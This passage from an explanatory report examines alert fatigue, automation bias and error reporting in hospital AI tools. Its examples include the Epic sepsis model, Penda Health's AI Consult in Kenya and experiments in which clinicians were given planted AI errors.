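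Ancker and colleagues tested for habituation by following six new reminders from the month they appeared, and found no steady decline in acceptance. But they also cite a study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The results may differ because a doctor can ignore a recruitment alert without neglecting the patient's care. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025), acceptance of alerts about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers stayed between 60% and 66% for five years. There were only 2,361 alerts in total, so most clinicians would have seen too few to stop noticing them.

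Learned distrust is harder to test because someone has to decide which alerts were wrong. Ancker and colleagues had over a million alerts, too many to judge this way, so they used repeats for the same patient in the same year as a proxy for uninformative alerts. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. For every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, acceptance fell by 10%. Either distrust or habituation to a message the clinician had already seen could explain this result. The best evidence for distrust comes from research on alarms in other settings, where people respond less as they learn that an alarm is unreliable.

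Interviews give a better idea of how doctors respond to alerts in the moment. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, spoke to 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. Some failed to notice alerts, especially those that didn't interrupt them. Others recognised an alert from its title, colour or layout and cancelled it without reading the rest. Many of these doctors did not feel fatigued, because cancelling took so little effort. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but the habit tended to return. The doctors also found some alerts useful even when they dismissed them quickly, because a glance reminded them of something. Interviews with 20 volunteers can't establish how common each pattern is, but they do show why click counts alone can't measure fatigue.

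### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of Epic's sepsis model is a well-known example of a widely used AI tool with poor alerts. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

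Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. Raising the threshold does this for any model, but it also causes more cases to be missed, which is a bad trade when the model ranks patients so poorly. Epic and the researchers also disagreed about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called Epic's definition, which is based on billing codes, imprecise.

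Epic released the second version in 2022. When Wong and colleagues compared the two at a sensitivity of 60%, positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for the old version and 13% to 26% for the new one. The old version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment, and the doctor would learn nothing new from the alert. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

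If every score above the new version's threshold counted as an alert, staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, silencing further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't make them more accurate. This may still be worthwhile, because repeated alerts were strongly associated with lower acceptance in New York.

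These studies measured the model's accuracy but not how staff reacted, so they establish only a likely cause of fatigue. The problem is not limited to sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) found that several of Epic's prediction tools were less accurate in outside tests than Epic had reported.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tried both a tool that gives advice only on request and one that interrupts clinicians. Its AI Consult uses a language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians requested advice in 21.7% of 258,106 visits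 in 2024, although use grew from 4% to 47% over eight months. They tended to ask about difficult cases and skip the tool when a case looked familiar. This design causes no alert fatigue, but it can't catch a mistake that the clinician doesn't suspect.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of an AI decision support tool, which runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis. It shows a green tick when the model identifies no concerns and a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore, when it identifies moderate ones. A serious safety concern triggers a red pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though she can still keep her original decision.

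Many of the design problems appeared only in testing. Acknowledging one red alert could make the software check a half-finished note, which triggered another red alert. Engineers changed the trigger to break the loop. The model also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required the clinics to change how they worked too much, so Penda relaxed the threshold. Missing vital signs still triggered red alerts. Penda added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was coming.

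In a study of almost 40,000 visits in early 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other clinicians, the tool ran silently, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was still red.

At first this rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the alerts had changed very little. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found them generally good. But when its staff watched clinicians at work, they saw that the system had become slow and advice was arriving late. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Many of the alerts that clinicians seemed to ignore may therefore have come too late to act on.

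Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, respected colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians and encouraged them to write notes during the visit. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among peers. The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without. The share of visits that started with a red result also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid some mistakes without being prompted by the tool. Coaching didn't reach everyone, and the clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again towards the end.

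Independent doctors who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool after coaching began. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference is encouraging evidence for coaching and measurement, but Penda was also improving the software's speed and thresholds during that month, so the study can't separate the effects of coaching and measurement from those of the software changes.

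OpenAI made the underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and chose the doctors who rated the records. Seven of the paper's eighteen authors worked at OpenAI. The raters didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which reduces the risk of bias. But they judged written records, and a tool that prompts people to write better notes can make care look better than it was.

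*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and had no OpenAI staff among its authors. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the tool but was compatible with no benefit.

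The trial added no incentives to use the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought only 28.4% of the clinicians' decisions were justified. Bad alerts can't explain most of the gap between the advice and what clinicians did. Fatigue might, but so might a lack of time, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes.

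### How fatigue reaches monitoring

If a doctor cancels patient alerts on sight because of their colour and layout, she will probably do the same with a monitoring warning that looks like them, and so won't read that the sepsis model has stopped receiving laboratory results. The warning would also add to the alerts she gets at each visit. A better design would replace the sepsis score with "Not available: no laboratory results since 06:00". This message needs no click, and she can't dismiss it and go on using an unreliable score.

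Fatigue also makes clinicians less likely to notice faults. A nurse who cancels every sepsis alert unread won't see that the alerts have begun to show the wrong patient's temperature. The dismissal rate on the dashboard may not reveal the fault either. If clinicians already dismiss 95% of alerts, a fault that makes every alert wrong can raise that rate by only five percentage points.

There is much less direct evidence about alert fatigue among the informatics staff and engineers who maintain AI tools than among clinicians. In the earlier example of a hospital with 20 tools, the informatics team would receive about 88 warnings a year, fewer than two a week, while the New York clinicians received a median of more than 4,000 reminders a year. AI warnings alone therefore seem unlikely to overload the team, though they could contribute to overload if the same people also handle hundreds of messages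 about servers and security. The team is more likely to learn to distrust the warnings, since only about one in 18 would be true. Improving the accuracy of the warnings would therefore probably help this team more than reducing their number.

Penda's managers faced a much larger volume, with over 8,000 model calls a day. They summarised the calls using the left-in-red rate and looked into individual cases when it seemed too high. An informatics team could do the same with routine results and keep separate warnings for faults that need action.

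### Five ways to reduce alert fatigue

The simplest remedy is to interrupt people only when they need to act immediately. Less urgent messages can still be useful. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a Penda clinician recalls a yellow prompt to check the heart of a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. But the Australian doctors often missed alerts that didn't interrupt them, so such alerts suit only problems that can wait. The informatics team should get a phone call when a sepsis model stops running, while a slow decline in its accuracy can be raised at the next review.

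Severity tiers help if they reflect the actual risk of error. At Penda, independent doctors found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits where the tool's last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. For decisions about tests, the figures were 29%, 33% and 31%, so the colours did not show where errors were more likely. A hospital needs to check its tiers against actual errors for each kind of warning. It also needs to keep the top tier rare so that red still signals danger. At Penda, nearly half of visits started with a red result.

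Bundling could help with patient alerts as well as monitoring warnings. An Australian doctor told Newton and colleagues that a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back would save a lot of attention. Bundling also reduces repeated alerts, which Ancker and colleagues consider a promising target. However, people can miss a new and serious problem if it arrives in a message they think they have already read. A bundled warning should interrupt again if the problem gets worse.

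Sending each warning to one named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, avoids the problem of ten people receiving it and each leaving it to someone else. For *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System*, Davidson, Ray and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten intensive care clinicians, who wanted alerts to go to the right role. One physician assistant said that chart alerts are easy to forget, but that a nurse who comes over with a concern makes people think twice. This supports having someone phone about the most serious faults, though ten people's preferences don't show that phoning works better than an on-screen alert.

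Hospitals can also remove alerts that nobody uses. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) describes a nursing informatics project that reduced interruptions by finding alerts to remove or redesign. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which override rates fell after irrelevant alerts were discontinued, but this doesn't prove that fatigue eased. Suppose clinicians override 98% of 500 useless alerts and 60% of 500 useful ones, a rate of 79% overall. If the hospital removes the useless alerts, the rate drops to 60% even if clinicians behave no differently. To tell whether fatigue has eased, hospitals need to check whether clinicians respond more often to the alerts that remain.

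Warnings that appear often and never lead to action are better candidates for removal than warnings that have never appeared, which may cover rare and dangerous faults. Some hospitals have tried software that learns which alerts each clinician ignores and hides them. But if a clinician ignores good alerts out of fatigue, the software will learn to hide those too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown that it is feasible to use this software, sort alerts by severity, and require clinicians to give a reason for overriding an alert. Evidence of feasibility is much weaker than a trial showing that any of these measures protects patients.

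### What an override rate can show

Override rates are easy to collect and usually high. Ancker and colleagues cite a range of 49% to 96%, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) notes that rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. Whether a high rate is bad depends on how many of the alerts were correct.

Suppose two wards each receive 200 sepsis alerts with a positive predictive value of 13%, so 26 are true and 174 are false. On the first ward, nurses examine every patient and correctly dismiss the 174 false alerts. On the second, tired nurses dismiss 174 alerts without reading them, including about 23 of the true ones. Both wards have the same override rate, 87%. A lower rate is not necessarily better, because at 50% nurses would be acting on at least 74 false alerts.

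Clinicians accepted 40% of the painkiller alerts for patients who had taken this kind of drug before, and 96% for patients who hadn't. A single overall rate would obscure this difference. Clinicians probably saw less danger in a drug the patient had already taken. Whether or not they were right, they were clearly distinguishing between patients rather than dismissing alerts automatically.

Sometimes an alert goes unanswered because nobody is there to answer it. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at a Korean hospital reassessed or treated 48.4% of 2,906 patients within 24 hours of an alert. The hospital's rapid response team worked only on weekdays from 7:00 to 18:00, or 55 of the week's 168 hours. Patients who got a response had fewer cardiac arrests than those who didn't (1.06%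 against 2.07%), but this doesn't prove that responding prevented arrests, because patients who had an arrest soon after the alert had less time to get a response. Some of the paper's authors worked for the tool's vendor.

| Reason for a high override rate | What else to look for | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor alerts | Nearly everyone dismisses them, and the patients turn out not to have the problem | Correct or retire the alert |
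| Good judgement | Dismissals depend on the patient, and clinicians often take another sensible action | Leave it, or add an exception for those patients |
| Fatigue | Clinicians dismiss true alerts about as often as false ones, especially when they receive many | Remove repeats and less useful alerts |
| Nobody available | Responses fall at night, at weekends or between shifts | Change who receives the alert |

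Measures of alert fatigue also depend on whether clicks are counted per alert or per patient. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* (2020) describes an alert that appeared 1.12 times per patient before a redesign and 4.92 times afterwards. Clicks per alert on its link fell from 60% to 14%, which would look like severe fatigue on a dashboard, although clinicians clicked the link 0.67 times per patient in both periods.

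An AI monitoring dashboard should show the number of alerts per patient next to the override rate. A sudden change in the override rate is a good reason to investigate, but the rate alone doesn't show the cause. To find it, a clinician could read 50 dismissed alerts each quarter and record how many needed action. If 45 were false, the tool needs attention. If 20 were true and nobody acted on them, the hospital needs to find out whether staff saw them, had time to respond or had stopped reading alerts.

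## Whether clinicians notice when AI is wrong

Clinicians who dismiss good alerts can also follow bad advice. Hospitals often rely on clinicians to catch it, and NHS guidance requires a human to make the final decision wherever staff use AI. *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024) criticises companies that develop a tool in isolation and then add the clinician as a "bolt-on" safety measure.

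### The argument for a clinician in the loop

A clinician can stop an AI error only if she looks at the case herself, has information that didn't come from the AI, recognises that the AI is wrong and feels free to disagree with it. If each of these conditions held in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, independently of the others, the clinician would stop only 41% of the errors.

Checking the AI's outputs properly also takes time. Habli and colleagues point out that a clinician who checks every output repeats much of the work she would have done without the AI. If she checks less, she has to trust the tool to some extent, and the hospital can't count on her to catch all the tool's mistakes.

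### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion over one's own judgement. For example, a radiologist may see a suspicious shadow but dismiss it because the AI called the image normal. Complacency means checking a tool too little because it has usually been right. A complacent radiologist may never see the shadow, because she only glances at images the tool has called normal. Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, declines over time. A radiologist at the end of a long session may miss the shadow even without an AI tool.

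Shorter sessions would help if vigilance declines over a session, but not if a radiologist defers to the tool in the first five minutes. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as they do all day for a ward nurse.

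Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people are poor monitors of machines that seldom fail. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where operators watched automatic systems and had to take over in an emergency. She noted that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

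Bainbridge concluded that automatic alarms had to monitor information that rarely changes, which raised the question of who would notice if the alarms failed. The same applies to an informatics analyst's dashboard that rarely changes, so it needs automatic warnings and someone to test them.

She also pointed out that if an organisation installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, those people are badly placed to judge its decisions, however closely they pay attention. A nurse can't recalculate a risk score from dozens of inputs, so she can only judge whether it seems reasonable for her patient.

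### Where readers look when the AI finds nothing

Eye tracking provides some direct evidence on whether clinicians still look at images when they use AI. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten NHS breast screening readers examined 60 mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47.

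The readers coped better with the tool's false alarms than with the cancers it missed. On 14 mammograms where the tool wrongly marked something, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. A mark gives readers a specific place to check and reject, but when the tool misses a cancer, they have to search the whole image with less apparent reason to do so.

The drop in sensitivity is large, but the test was artificial because the tool had missed a cancer in 23% of the mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first readers at five NHS services found 7.54 cancers per 1,000 women, so such misses must be far rarer in routine work. This doesn't necessarily make the readers' task easier, since people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer, as Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher on visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging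 (2025).

In another eye-tracking study, reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women more accurately with AI and spent longer looking at areas that contained real lesions. Taib's readers, by contrast, changed how they examined the images only when the AI was wrong. The findings differ on the effect of correct marks, but the main results are compatible because AI can improve average performance and still make readers worse at finding the cancers it misses.

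### When the clinician and the AI share a blind spot

A clinician's information is most independent of the AI's when she has met the patient. Habli and colleagues give the example of the "end of the bed" test, in which a doctor judges how ill someone looks. An algorithm that uses only electronic records can't do this.

A pathologist and an AI tool that examine the same slide are not fully independent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. In 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI, the tool's displayed prediction was wrong. The pathologists' final diagnosis was correct in 26 of these readings and matched the wrong prediction in 93.

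The AI didn't cause most of those matches. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without it, and in the other 12 the pathologist changed a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. A case that is hard for the tool may be hard for the pathologist too. The pathologist's review is therefore a weaker safeguard than a second opinion based on different evidence, even if nobody defers to the AI.

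### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers have tested whether clinicians recognise AI errors by deliberately giving them bad advice. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

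*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on written cases of acute breathing failure. The clinicians diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model, such as one that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia.

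Later experiments use language models. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

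| Experiment | What the wrong advice is compared with | Score in the comparison | Score with wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Correct advice | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| The same, moderately experienced readers | Correct advice | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| The same, very experienced readers | Correct advice | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | No AI | 73.0% | 61.7% |
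| Qazi and colleagues | Unaltered advice | 84.9% | 73.3%, with errors in half the cases |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The mammography experiment had no readings without advice, so its gap combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The Pakistani figures probably understate the effect of a single error, because three of the six cases had sound advice. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from the three altered cases, the loss on those was about 28 points.

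Experience reduced automation bias in mammography but didn't remove it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, experience seemed to protect readers completely. Inexperienced readers rated the scan normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated it normal in 19 of 30 readings in both conditions. The study had only nine readers, and it tested false findings, which Taib's experienced readers also handled well.

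In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) examined when doctors give up a correct answer. The 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 responses, however, the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors abandoned their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited source supported the model, compared with 2 of the 25 where they thought none did.

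The numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have been more willing to believe that a source supported it. The study still gives a plausible account of which errors doctors miss. They accepted many wrong answers that looked well supported but resisted those that looked unsupported.

Experiments show that AI can mislead clinicians, but not how often this happens on a ward, where tools make fewer mistakes and patients can be harmed. Evidence from practice is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the false diagnoses, which implies that they rejected most of the others, but 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

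*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a language model's assessments. The researchers did barely better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the model from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the trial didn't test whether doctors would notice a wrong assessment.

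### Reluctance to disagree

A clinician may recognise that the AI is wrong and still follow it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology trainees saw misleading risk estimates, then sorted breast images into standard categories of suspicion and recommended what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that checked only the categories would have missed these errors.

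Junior clinicians may find it harder to disagree with an AI. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant surgeon worried that a junior doctor might not feel able to question an AI's confident answer, and 17 of the 22 people interviewed raised concerns about confident errors. These are opinions about what might happen, not observations of junior doctors. Habli and colleagues write that people may blame a clinician when something goes wrong, even if the clinician was trying to stop the AI from doing something unusual.

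Wrong advice can also mislead clinicians when they think it comes from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent. Clinicians also reject good advice, as they did at Penda. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. Simply urging staff to distrust AI could therefore replace errors from following wrong advice with errors from rejecting good advice.

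### Loss of skill after routine use

If clinicians rely on AI for long enough, they may become less able to check it. Bainbridge warned that operators who stop controlling an industrial plant by hand lose the skills they need in an emergency. She also suspected that early automated plants were benefiting from the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

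The main clinical evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors performed 1,443 colonoscopies without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

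The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall. Doctors who were used to the AI might also have been less careful without it, which isn't the same as losing a skill. Sánchez found no other direct study of skill loss, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

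In a separate trial of 685 patients, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may therefore benefit while the tool works but do worse when it fails or the hospital switches it off. Sánchez suggests that departments periodically measure how well staff perform without AI. The right frequency is unknown, but a hospital needs measurements from before the tool arrived to detect a decline.

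### Why one clinician can't see a three-point fall

Suppose a radiologist never defers to the AI, never tires and learns the right answer for every scan. She reads 100 scans a month with a tool whose accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. The tool's errors rise from an average of 10 a month to 13. Even before the fall, it would have made 13 or more errors in about one month in five.

She would need to tally about 670 scans to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That would take nearly seven months, or more than two years if she learned the right answer for only a quarter of her scans. A department with 20 such radiologists could reach 670 in ten days if every scan were checked and someone combined the results.

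A fall in an AI tool's sensitivity is harder to notice in breast screening because cancer is rare. At 7.54 detected cancers per 1,000 women, a radiologist who reads 500 women's mammograms a month sees about four cancers a month. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 85% to 82%, it would miss one more of her patients' cancers about every nine months. To detect the change with the same error rates, she would need to see about 920 cancers, which would take roughly 20 years. Even a service that screens 50,000 women a year would need about two and a half years.

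If accuracy instead fell suddenly from 90% to 50%, the radiologist in the first example would see 50 errors a month and would probably notice within days. Clinicians can detect a collapse like this, but a hospital can't conclude that accuracy is stable just because they report no problems.

An AI model's errors can go unnoticed for a long time. Sánchez notes that hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model before an outside test revealed that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

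In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a good AI tool might overlook a change after the tool or the mammography machine is updated. She recommends regularly testing the AI on a separate set of images that represents the hospital's own patients.

### Which changes to the interface help

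Asking clinicians for their own judgement before they see the AI's may reduce automation bias, because it gives them an answer to defend. It also gives the hospital a record of who changed their mind. Doctors in the skin disease study answered first, yet still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so answering first may have prevented other errors. Sánchez also recommends forming a diagnosis before consulting AI, but notes that nobody has evaluated how this affects diagnostic performance.

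General warnings about a known fault may have little effect. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A notice such as "This tool may make mistakes" gives a doctor no way to tell which results to doubt. A doctor could act on a more specific notice, such as "Misses small nodules on scanner 3 since Tuesday's update. Search these scans unaided." Whether this would work better is untested, so hiding the result remains the safer choice for a serious fault.

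Showing the AI's uncertainty could direct attention to doubtful cases, but only if the uncertainty estimates are accurate. A tool that has stopped receiving laboratory results may still report high confidence in a wrong answer. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision support tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, while their confidence didn't track the tool's accuracy. The tool's developers are now adding signs of certainty to the interface. In March 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial by Lahore University of Management Sciences, was recruiting 50 participants. It combines colour-coded confidence signals with information about the model's baseline accuracy.

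Explanations have the most disappointing record. Jabbour and colleagues gave half their clinicians heatmaps of the parts of a chest X-ray that had influenced the model. The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the explanations recovered only 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some heatmaps clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients. Even so, the heatmaps didn't reliably help clinicians reject the model's prediction.

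Other studies also suggest that explanations do little to protect doctors from AI errors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which AI predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 88.5%. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors a language model's reasoning didn't reduce the harm from its biased answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

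The common weakness may be that an explanation is often as hard to check as the answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research in which people deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to verify. A link to the exact laboratory result or sentence in the record would probably help more than a paragraph of reasoning, because the doctor can compare it with the AI's statement in seconds. But as the skin disease study shows, a real source can appear to support a wrong answer.

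### What clinicians catch that statistics miss

These experiments may underestimate how well clinicians notice errors, because they mostly test plausible errors in written cases or images, without a patient to examine. At work, clinicians often have information that no monitoring system collects. A doctor can see that a patient with a low risk score is grey and sweating. She can also reject a draft note that records an examination she never performed.

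Suppose an imaging tool names the wrong side of the body whenever a scanner saves a mirrored image, which happens to one patient in 1,000. The fault lowers the tool's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, far too little to show on the department's charts. But a radiologist who sees a broken left wrist described as a right one can identify the error from a single case, and her report could help the informatics team find every other affected patient.

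Reports of AI errors are useful even when the people who file them can't see a pattern, as with the neck artery failures at Mayo. Rates of clinicians' agreement with the AI are a poor substitute, because a rise, such as that at one FAMOS trust, could mean either better judgement or less checking.

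## Fitting monitoring and error reporting into clinical work

A radiologist who notices that an AI tool has labelled a left wrist as a right one can help other patients only if she reports the error. Whether she does depends a good deal on how much reporting interrupts her work and on what happened the last time she reported something.

### Workflow fit and usability

Workflow fit is how well a tool matches the order, place and timing of its users' existing work, and the other tools they use. An error form fits a radiologist's work if she can reach it from the screen where she reads scans, during her usual pause before opening the next one. It also has to take little effort. If she must open another program, log in and copy out the scan's number, she will probably put off the report and then forget it.

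A tool can be easy to use and still not fit into clinical work. A form can have clear labels, take thirty seconds to complete and do well in a usability test, yet be on a part of the intranet that nobody visits during a shift. Advice from an easy tool can also appear at the wrong time, as AI Consult's colour-coded advice did in Nairobi when clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had left.

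A regulator's permission to sell a tool is poor evidence that it fits clinical work, because the documents behind that permission may contain little about how the tool works in routine care, as El Arab and colleagues point out. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) lists poor fit with clinical workflows among the common barriers to such tools, but on little evidence. The review team screened 10,875 records up to May 2022 and found only 13 studies of tools in real use. Nine of those studies named factors that had helped or hindered implementation, and three of the nine mentioned compatibility with existing work.

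### A nurse who doubts a score

Human factors researchers, who study how people and systems work together, have models for finding such mismatches. One of the best known in health care is SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, which Pascale Carayon and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published in 2006. It describes work as a person doing tasks with tools in a physical environment and an organisation. Together, these five elements shape how care happens, which affects results for patients and staff.

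Suppose a nurse opens a patient's chart at 3 a.m. and finds a high sepsis score. The main reason listed is a raised lactate, a blood test result that can indicate sepsis. As far as she knows, nobody has taken blood from this patient since yesterday morning. The result could be old or belong to another patient.

| Element | What gets in her way | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person | She knows about the blood test but not how the model gets its data | Ask only what she saw, not what she thinks went wrong |
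| Tasks | She has to check this patient first, and has five others | Let her flag the score now and add details later |
| Tools | The alert has no answer for "this looks wrong", and the incident form is in another program | Add that answer, and attach the score, its inputs and the software version automatically |
| Physical environment | She is at a shared computer in a corridor, which logs her out after a few minutes | Save unfinished reports |
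| Organisation | The informatics team works office hours, and nobody has told her whether a doubtful score is an incident | Give her a night contact for faults that could affect other patients |

If the alert offers only the three answers that nurses in San Diego had, a nurse who recognises a data fault will probably choose the one for no suspected infection. The dashboard would then count the fault as an ordinary disagreement about a patient. Training the nurse wouldn't solve this, because the alert has no option for reporting a data fault.

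The five elements also affect one another. An extra answer in the alert would make reporting much easier, but if 300 nurses each used it once a month, the informatics team would get ten reports a day. If each took 15 minutes to investigate, the hospital would have to find someone to do two and a half hours of work a day. SEIPS is useful for finding obstacles like these before launch, but somebody has to watch nurses on a night shift to learn which of them matters most.

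### How sixteen radiologists monitor AI

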